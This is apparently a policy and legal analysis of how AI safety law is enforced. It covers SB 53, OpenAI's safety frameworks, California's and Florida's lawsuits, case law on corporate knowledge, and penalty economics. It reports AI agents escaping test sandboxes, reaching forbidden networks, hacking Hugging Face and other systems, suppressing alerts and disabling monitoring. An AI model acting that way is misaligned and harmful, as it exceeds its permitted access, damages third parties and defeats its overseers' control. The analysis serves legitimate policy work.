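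If the judge accepted OpenAI's interpretation, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and expert judgement because, by its own account, it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not rule out long-range autonomy in the more advanced one. But the state has the burden of proof, so the developer benefits when nobody can measure an ability reliably.

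The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. There appears to be no public record of action on the complaint since.

### The complaint about the Astra models

The Midas Project made further allegations in September, and its case looks stronger than before. The new allegations rely on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and identifies as its safety framework under SB 53. The document covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation. A model in the top tier for loss of control would outperform the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring could not reliably rule out that it was evading human control.

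*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model released since May, including a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, had no sections matching the four risks. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, the framework does not assess loss of control.

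OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

The missing tiers may not be a violation on their own. OpenAI's framework commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and does not expressly promise to publish each model's tier. OpenAI could say that it assigned the tiers internally or that assigning them was not practicable.

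The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to explain. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. SB 53 requires companies to summarise, in the report on each new frontier model, the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks and the results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any assessment of loss of control it carried out for Astra, and if it carried out none, it appears to have broken its framework. The state might be able to argue both violations without knowing which one occurred.

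OpenAI might respond that its system cards covered the same material under different headings. A judge could compare the documents, and the state would not have to measure how autonomous a model is. The state would still have to prove that training Astra took more than 10^26 operations.

The California Attorney General does not appear to have responded publicly to the September complaint. Two weeks after the complaint, the office announced the subpoena to OpenAI, described its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

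### Vague promises and precise ones

Some statements in OpenAI's framework are nearly impossible to break. One is that the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts, which does not require it to seek any. Others depend on the company's own judgement, such as a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards that reduce risk to "acceptable levels". To prove a violation of these, the state would have to show that no reasonable company could have considered the safeguards appropriate, or persuade a court to apply a standard that the framework does not contain.

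Other promises are specific enough to test. In the framework, OpenAI states that it encrypts its model weights in storage and in transit. An investigator who found an unencrypted copy of a covered model's weights would have strong evidence of a breach.

Even a specific promise may not cover the failure that matters. OpenAI states in its framework that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", which limits their connections to the outside. OpenAI had sandboxes and restricted access during the Hugging Face attack, but the agents found a way out. It had promised to use this safeguard but had not guaranteed that it would work. OpenAI's risk assessments under the framework also cover internally used models only "in some cases", and an unreleased research model did most of the hacking.

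A company can also change the promises in its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to drop a safety test, releases a model without it on 2 March and publishes the change on 30 March. The state could argue that the published version still applied on 2 March. The company could argue that it had already changed its framework and announced the change on time. The Act does not settle this question, and it sets no standard for how good the company's justification must be.

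Moving a promise to another document may have a similar effect. The Midas Project's February complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI adopted a separate document to meet what it calls "baseline legal requirements", and wrote that the Preparedness Framework covers some practices that go further. The new document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's code of practice, so the company had reasons besides the complaint for writing it. But breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may now be harder to punish as a breach of the framework that SB 53 requires. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have kept such a promise, the rule against misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply.

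These possibilities encourage companies to draft cautiously, because each test a company names is another promise the state can check. Its lawyers will have good reason to suggest replacing "will" with "may", though the company may still choose to be precise because customers, employees or investors value precision.

### Violations that anyone can reproduce

Some harmful behaviour is much easier to prove because anyone with access to the product can reproduce it. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Most targets were women, but some were children. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often right below the request.

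California's Attorney General opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and two days later sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. The images did not involve catastrophic risk, so the state relied on laws other than SB 53.

To enforce a ban on making such images, the state mainly has to prove that the system produced the image, that the image shows a real person in a sexual way, and that the person did not consent. The public posts are evidence of the first two, and the person in the photograph can testify about consent. The state can prove that the image exists without the company's records, but it may need them to prove what the company's managers knew.

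Investigators can also repeat the test after the company announces a fix. In January, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues, all clothed. Even after xAI announced new restrictions, Grok produced sexualised versions in most of their attempts, including when they told it that the people had not consented.

Failing once to get a banned image from a chatbot does not show that the system is safe, because the same request can produce different results. If the chatbot produces a banned image in 5% of attempts, a tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. Testers should save every request and result with its date, since the company may change the system before a trial. They also need legal advice before testing for images of child abuse, because creating such an image is generally a crime even when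 the purpose is to expose a fault.

How much a reproduced image proves depends on what a ban, such as the EU's new one, forbids. If the violation is producing the image, reproducing it in a test may be nearly enough to prove the violation. If the violation is failing to take reasonable precautions, the image proves only that the precautions failed, and the authority still has to show that they were inadequate.

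Lawmakers could write some rules on catastrophic risk so that outsiders can detect violations. For example, they could require a released model to refuse a list of requests for help with biological weapons, and let authorised testers check this through the public product. This would not work for unreleased models, missing internal reviews or poor protection of model weights, which outsiders cannot observe.

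### Precise rules or broad principles

A precise rule specifies what a company must do, such as reporting every theft of model weights within 72 hours. A broad principle sets a goal, such as taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and leaves a court or regulator to decide what the company had to do to meet it.

Violations of a precise rule are easier to prove, and the rule gives a negligent developer clear instructions. But an evasive developer can stay just outside its terms, and it covers only the dangers lawmakers foresee. When California legislators wrote SB 53's incident list in 2025, they did not make an attack on another company by escaped AI agents reportable in its own right.

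A broad principle can cover a danger that nobody foresaw. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would for example have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. But proving a violation requires showing what a careful company would have done, and AI developers do not yet agree on this. A trial would probably depend on competing expert testimony, and the defendant would employ many of the best experts.

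SB 53's framework duty has some of the disadvantages of both approaches. A company can make its promises as vague as a broad principle, but the state cannot ask a court to require reasonable care instead. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

Precise rules look better for incident reports. Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed. They would also cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. They want a regulator to have the power to update the list and demand more details, and they would expand reporting on models that companies use only internally. Companies could limit the burden by sending a brief notice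 first and a fuller report later, or by combining less urgent incidents into periodic reports.

Some of these triggers would be hard to enforce because a company could always claim that it had expected an event. To disprove this, the state would need evidence of what the company's staff had believed. Violations would be easier to prove if the triggers were observable events, such as someone copying model weights without permission, an agent reaching a network that its developer had tried to block, or an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission. Server logs could establish each of these without anyone having to decide whether the agent meant to deceive, and sometimes the victim's logs alone would be enough.

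A longer list would produce more reports, but officials could probably manage them. If OpenAI had reported each of the 80 or so losses of control it admitted to California, officials would have had about 80 short forms to read. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack, according to Mission Local.

Frameworks need a different fix. A legislature could set minimum tests and security measures, so that companies gain less by promising little. It could also restore the July draft's requirement for "specific detail" and make changes to a framework take effect only when the company publishes them. The state would then know which promises applied on the day of a release. Minimum tests would need regular updates as models improve, and a company could pass all of them and still miss a new danger. A general duty of reasonable care would help in those cases,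 but they would still be much harder to prove than a missing test.

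## Suing or prosecuting under general law

California officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but the state sued the company over the attack. It sued under two laws that apply to every kind of business, one of them from 1872. Such laws have no computing or revenue threshold, so they also cover small developers and models that took little computation to train.

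By the time California sued, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot, Boone reports. A February 2025 analysis by the National Association of Attorneys General of how existing state laws apply to AI identified laws on consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection as the main tools, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. A state with few specialists can hire outside lawyers. The firm representing Kentucky had a leading role in the lawsuits over opioids and social media addiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

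### What each claim requires

| Claim | What the enforcer must prove | Mental state | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | The company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead the public | Usually none | More likely than not |
| Unfair practice | The harm to the public outweighs the benefits, or the conduct offends an established public policy | Usually none | More likely than not |
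| Public nuisance | The company helped cause a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares | Varies; sometimes knowledge of the hazard | More likely than not |
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and thereby caused harm | None | More likely than not |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The company made an important false statement, and someone justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss | Knowledge that the statement was false, or in some states recklessness, and intent that others rely on it | Usually more likely than not |
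| Wire fraud, a federal crime | The defendant used interstate electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through important falsehoods | Intent to defraud | Beyond reasonable doubt |

California's Unfair Competition Law covers both deceptive and unfair practices. The state does not have to show that anyone believed a misleading statement or lost money because of it. Unlike SB 53, the law does not exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. It also covers statements that don't concern catastrophic risk, so a misleading general assurance about cybersecurity can violate it even though the assurance might fall outside SB 53.

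The same law bans "unlawful" business practices, so the state can use it to punish a breach of another statute. California could try this with SB 53, but it would first have to prove that the developer breached SB 53.

Public nuisance is less predictable. Courts developed it for problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and they disagree about how far it extends to modern products. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance law to the marketing of a legal product.

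Criminal charges fit AI safety failures less well. The wire fraud law protects money and property, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that a licence is not property while the state still holds it. Lying to a safety regulator is therefore not wire fraud unless the lie was part of a scheme to get money from someone, such as customers or investors. A separate federal crime covers false statements to federal agencies, but reports under SB 53 go to California.

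Federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against a malicious developer who told its agents to attack a hospital, if they could identify and arrest someone.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed "Does", a standard way to leave room for more defendants. It names no executives.

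The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and news reports describe no claim under it. The introduction alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's framework duty, but the state uses this allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

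The state's main argument is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could carry out cyberattacks, yet deliberately removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment they could escape. The allegations rest partly on OpenAI's public statements and partly on what its staff knew.

| Allegation | Basis | Evidence already public |
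|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes | Public statements | The statements themselves, and OpenAI's admission that agents escaped |
| OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | Public statements | The warnings themselves |
| OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped | Internal knowledge | OpenAI's report that staff saw forbidden internet access in May and investigated an alert in June |
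| OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate | Internal knowledge | On-call staff advised against stopping a run in June; staff closed the known holes and restarted tests in July |
| OpenAI broke its own policies, and its culture put growth ahead of safety | Internal knowledge | Little |

The public statements are the easier part of the case because OpenAI can hardly deny making them. The dispute will be over whether they were misleading. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable reader would take a promise to use sandboxes as a guarantee against escapes.

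The words "ignored or missed" cover two kinds of failure, since a company that ignores a warning knows about the danger, while one that misses it may only be careless. The state can allege both because the Unfair Competition Law does not require intent. But Bonta has said publicly that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). Knowledge could still affect the penalty, because California judges consider how wilful a violation was when they set it.

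The state had little internal evidence when it sued, since it accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its subpoenas. It makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a party believes but has not confirmed first-hand. The introduction says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead says the company learned of it from an alert on its own network. The state will need internal records to show who knew what before then.

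To win on public nuisance, the state must show a threat to the public and not only to Hugging Face. The complaint therefore describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. It also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

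OpenAI can respond that it has fixed the problem. Xinhua reports that the company has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Its spokesman also told Boone that it had created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. But the state has some evidence that the danger continues. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

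California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the violations. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the model that did most of the hacking was never for sale.

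The order could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to have a person review every alert about an agent reaching the internet and pause the test until the review is finished. If OpenAI failed to do so, the state would only have to prove that it had disobeyed the order, without arguing again about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. But judges have little experience of AI testing, and an order that names particular safeguards could quickly become outdated.

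OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem common to every major lab. This may be a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it is a weaker defence in court, because OpenAI can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable if every lab had identified it.

In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and there appears to be no public record of a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI. The company could seek to have the case dismissed before trial by arguing that it broke no law even if every alleged fact is true.

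### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over harm to people who use ChatGPT. The state alleges that the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children, while OpenAI assured families that it was safe. Alexandra Andhov, a law professor, calls the suit one of the most significant actions a state has brought against an AI company (Andhov (2026), in *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?*).

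Florida's complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). NBC Palm Springs (2026) also lists gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. Florida seeks damages, court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's consumer law allows those penalties only for wilful violations, which include cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

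In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and relies on "information and belief" for everything else. The statements include a LinkedIn post assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements that show the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but don't disclose that it makes mistakes. The state also disclaims any federal claim, probably to stop OpenAI from moving the case to federal court.

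Executives are generally liable for a company's wrongdoing only if they took part in it or directed it, so the state alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and directed the company's safety policies. To prove this, it will probably need approvals, meeting notes or testimony from people who worked with him. The complaint quotes an unnamed board member's harsh opinion of Altman's honesty from a magazine article, but a judge would probably not admit that as evidence of what he did.

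Altman's public statements are easier to prove. Florida quotes him describing GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". But courts often treat exaggerated praise of a product as sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally.

In announcing the suit, the Florida Attorney General also alleged that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Fortune, 2026). In October, it responded to the states' chatbot lawsuits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

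Florida can point to people who died or were injured, and records of their conversations with ChatGPT may still exist. Negligence therefore fits better here than it would for a skipped safety test that has not yet hurt anyone. But Florida must still show that the chatbot's answers contributed to each harm, and a defendant can blame the shooter, an existing illness or other influences.

### What counts as reasonable care

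A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, but it shows why experts could disagree about an AI developer's duties.

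Suppose better monitoring would cost $5 million and would prevent an AI escape that could do $1 billion of damage. If the chance of that escape is 1%, the expected loss is $10 million, so a reasonable company would pay for the monitoring. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the company could reasonably decline. Nobody has enough experience of escapes to choose confidently between these estimates.

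When courts cannot measure a risk, they often look at what other companies do. That might help OpenAI if, as METR told Congress, many of its competitors also rely mainly on AI monitors. But common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that radio receivers would have picked up. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

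A developer's safety framework can be evidence of what the developer considered reasonable, although a court need not accept the framework as the legal standard. After July 2026, any developer would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an escape, so conduct that might have been reasonable before then could now be negligent.

A careless company may owe nothing under negligence law if it caused only financial loss. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they lost because of a large gas leak, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. OpenAI could raise a similar objection if Hugging Face sued it in negligence for the cost of responding to the attack.

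### Knowledge inside a company

Fraud requires proof of what someone was thinking, and in a large company the relevant knowledge may be divided among many people. At OpenAI, different people saw the warning signs in May, June and July, and it is unclear whether any one person knew about all of them.

Some courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew to prove what a company knew. In 1987, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who split them among several cheques. The court ruled that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. This approach works better for crimes that require only knowledge than for crimes that require an intent to deceive. Other courts have refused to combine the knowledge of innocent employees into a guilty intention that none of them had.

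A company generally commits fraud only through an employee who intended to defraud someone. If a press officer announces that a model passed every safety test, and only an engineer in another department knows that it failed one, it may be that neither of them intended to mislead anyone. Prosecutors would have to find a person who knew about both the failed test and the announcement.

Disagreement among experts makes it harder to prove what an executive believed. If one adviser warned the executive that a model was dangerous and another called the risk negligible, the executive can claim to have believed the second. Proving that the first adviser was right would not disprove that claim. Prosecutors would need evidence such as a message in which the executive accepted the warning and decided to conceal it.

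An evasive executive might avoid receiving such messages. American criminal law partly addresses this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who orders staff to delete an alarming test result without reading it may qualify, but one who never asks about testing probably does not.

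### Elizabeth Holmes and Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In January 2022, a federal jury in California convicted her of three counts of wire fraud against investors and one of conspiring to defraud them. The jury acquitted her on all four counts involving patients and could not agree on three other investor counts. A judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

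Prosecutors could show the jury specific falsehoods that Holmes had told investors who then sent money. Investors had received reports on Theranos's technology with the logos of Pfizer and another drug company. Neither company had approved the reports, and Holmes admitted in court that she had added the logos herself. Investors also testified about revenue forecasts far above what Theranos was earning. The three wire fraud convictions covered transfers totaling about $144 million.

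The patient counts took more steps to prove. Patients testified about wrong results, including one that suggested a miscarriage and another that indicated HIV, but they had not dealt with Holmes. Prosecutors had to convince the jury that she knew the tests were unreliable and intended to cheat patients out of what they paid.

Every laboratory makes mistakes, so a few wrong results do not show how often a test fails. Theranos had a database that might have shown the overall error rates. The company gave prosecutors an encrypted copy in 2018 and then dismantled the original system, but prosecutors lacked a password needed to open the copy. The jury heard that the company had voided tens of thousands of results, but never saw an analysis of the whole database.

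Later in 2022, a separate jury convicted Holmes's deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, on all 12 counts, including those concerning patients. Balwani had overseen the laboratory, so prosecutors could connect him more directly to the tests. The verdicts show that prosecutors could prove patient fraud, but that an executive further from operational decisions may escape that part of a case.

Investors in AI companies could provide better evidence for a fraud case than the public can. If an executive gives investors a forged report on a model's biological-weapons test, prosecutors can identify the document, who sent it and how much money the investors then put in, and they do not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

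### Mark Forkner and Boeing

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down, contributed to both crashes. Forkner's job included giving the Federal Aviation Administration information it used to decide how much training pilots needed. More training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines.

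Prosecutors alleged that Forkner learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told the FAA's evaluators, and hid this from them. The FAA then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud against airlines, so they had to connect his alleged deception of the FAA to the money the airlines paid for the aircraft.

The prosecutors' best-known evidence was a message Forkner had sent to a colleague after using a flight simulator: "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" suggests that he had believed his earlier statements. Prosecutors still had to prove that he understood the change and then deliberately concealed it. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, that his message described a problem with the simulator, and that the government was using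 him as a scapegoat.

In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts after deliberating for less than two hours. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded this one. But the jurors could not determine from the message alone what the engineers had explained to him or what he understood.

Boeing had settled its own criminal case in January 2021. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's evaluators, and it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and the families of those killed. A company may make such an admission to end a case, but prosecutors still have to prove an individual's guilt from the beginning.

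### Should executives face prosecution?

SB 53 provides only civil penalties, which apply to the developer. A legislature could also make it a crime for an executive to knowingly break a safety rule. This would target evasive developers and leave honest mistakes to civil law.

The case for prosecuting individuals is that they make a company's decisions, while its shareholders usually pay its fines. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. Personal liability would also help employees resist bad instructions. A safety manager whose boss wants to skip a promised test could reply that approving the release would be a crime.

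Prosecutors have won cases of this kind when a rule was specific and records of violations reached senior executives. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, who had run the mining company Massey Energy, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. The evidence included regular reports of violations and phone calls he had recorded. He served a year in prison. The jury acquitted him of more serious charges, including making false statements about safety.

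A legislature could also drop the requirement of knowledge. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rodent-infested warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so. His fine was $250. Such a rule avoids most of the difficulty of proving intent, but prison would be a harsh punishment for a negligent AI executive when experts still disagree about which precautions are reasonable.

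Even a crime limited to knowing breaches could make companies less open. Executives might ask for fewer written reports and encourage staff to discuss problems in person. Employees who fear prosecution can use their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to refuse to answer questions, so investigators might learn less about how an accident happened. Prosecutors may also charge a mid-level employee who wrote a careless message instead of the people who set the deadlines, because those people left no record.

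The present framework duty would be a poor basis for a crime. A court could hardly imprison an executive for failing to provide "appropriate" safeguards. And if breaking a clear promise could lead to prison, lawyers would have even more reason to keep promises vague.

A narrower crime looks more workable. The law could require a named executive to sign a statement of specific facts before each release, such as which tests the company ran and on which version of the model. It could punish anyone who knowingly signed a false statement, falsified a result or destroyed the records. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, and the signature would at least show that the executive had seen the statement.

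An executive's signature on a false claim does not prove that the executive knew it was false. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first to stand trial under that law. Five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. An AI safety law would have the same problem unless it also required executives to keep the test records they relied on, so that prosecutors could compare what the executives signed with what they had read.

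## Whether penalties deter

Even an authority that can prove a violation and collect the fine may not change anyone's behaviour, because a company that expects to gain more than it will pay has a reason to break the rule anyway. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be using their time and money in some other way. For fines, Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write this condition as

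g > p × f

where *g* is the gain from the violation, *p* is the probability that the authority catches and fines the offender, and *f* is the fine. The product *p × f* is the expected penalty. A calculating company complies when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain.

### A $57 million violation

A hypothetical developer has the same revenue as Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The developer skips some of the biological-weapons tests it promised and releases a model early. The head start earns it an extra 1% of one month's revenue, or about $57 million.

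| Rule | Maximum penalty | What would outweigh a $57 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 57 proved violations |
| SB 53, earlier draft | $10 million per violation | 6 proved violations |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 20 proved violations |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About 22,700 proved violations |
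| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, about $2 billion | A 2.8% chance of the full fine |

The state figures assume that the company will certainly pay. If only 8% of violations end in a sanction, as in the earlier illustration, the expected penalty for one breach of SB 53 is at most $80,000. The fine would have to be about $710 million to outweigh the gain at that rate. The EU's maximum fine is nearly three times that, so EU law can deter this violation if the Commission is willing to impose large fines. But if only 1.4% of violations end in a sanction, the expected penalty is about $29 million even at the EU maximum, half of what the company gained.

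The EU's cap is also a weaker deterrent for a fast-growing company, because it depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year of revenue at that rate would put the cap at $168 million, and the chance of a full fine would have to be 34% to outweigh the same gain. A slow investigation could help the Commission, because the company's turnover, and therefore the cap, may have grown by the time of the decision.

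The $57 million could overstate or understate the value of a head start. It is revenue, and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 15%. At that margin, the extra profit would be $8.5 million, less than the penalties for nine violations of SB 53. But a developer might also value a head start for the customers or investors it attracts, and a company that thinks the first to build a certain model will dominate the market could value a head start at billions.

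Legislators reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among the changes they made to the bill to address opponents' concerns. A $10 million maximum would not have deterred the hypothetical developer from a single violation either, but it would have made several violations expensive.

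Penalties can also be based on the harm instead of the gain. Polinsky and Shavell show that, when the probability of a fine is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that probability. If skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million. With an 8% chance of a sanction, the fine should be $125 million, which is 125 times SB 53's cap.

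A 1% chance of a $1 billion fine has the same expected value as a 10% chance of a $100 million fine, so raising the fine looks like a cheaper way to deter offenders than hiring investigators. In the simplest version of the theory, governments should set fines as high as offenders can pay and spend little on catching them. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to go that far, including that juries may hesitate to convict when the penalty is severe. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

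### What counts as one violation

SB 53 ties the penalty to the "severity of the violation" but leaves courts to decide how to count violations. If a developer promised 90 tests and ran 30, the state could claim 60 violations and ask for $60 million, just above the gain in the example. The company would reply that it made one release without the full set of tests and could owe at most $1 million.

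How violations are counted matters even more in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to, the two defendants together would owe at most about $400,000. If it instead counted every user who read a misleading assurance about safety, one million readers would raise the maximum to $5 billion.

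California courts have often counted violations by the number of people or messages involved. In 1973, the state's Supreme Court counted a violation for each customer that door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers had misled, rather than for each lie. In 1979, an appeals court held that a newspaper advertisement was at least one violation, with further violations for the people who read it or responded to it. That reasoning would support counting the readers of a misleading blog post, though the state would need evidence of how many people read it.

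The largest recent example concerns pelvic mesh, a surgical implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon. A judge found that Ethicon had wilfully misled people about the implant's health risks. The appeals court's opinion, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, records 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 per violation, the penalties came to nearly $344 million.

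The judge counted every piece of material as a violation under both laws, whether or not a consumer had read or even received it, according to *Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties*, from the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits against businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued during the appeal that courts should instead count the consumers a company advertised to, because one consumer may receive many messages. The appeals court removed only the penalties for sales conversations, because the state had no evidence of what the salespeople had said. It left more than $300 million in place, according to *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal* (2022).

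A high count of violations does not guarantee a large total penalty, because judges also choose the amount per violation. In a case against a private university, a court set the penalty at $9 for each misleading sales call, which added up to $22 million. The appeals court found that the judge had wrongly included some of the calls, according to Severson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC (2024) 100 Cal.App.5th 485*. If each of the two OpenAI defendants had to pay $9 for each of a million readers, they would owe $18 million in total.

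This uncertainty may make developers more careful, because they cannot safely assume that their penalties will be small. But the risk of a multibillion-dollar penalty applies mainly to public statements, so it also gives developers a reason to say less about safety. It does little to discourage breaches that involve no misleading statement.

California's public prosecutors can now demand a company's profits from a violation as well as civil penalties, according to Steptoe. Taking the profits does not deter by itself, because the company loses them only if the state wins. If the state had an 8% chance of winning, a developer that gained $57 million would still keep about $52 million on average. Taking the profits makes a given fine more effective, but some fine is still necessary.

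### Developers whom fines do not deter

A fine cannot take more than a company has. Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. If a start-up with $20 million in assets faces a 10% chance of a $500 million penalty, its expected loss is $2 million, not $50 million. Any penalty above $20 million has the same effect on its decision as a penalty of exactly $20 million.

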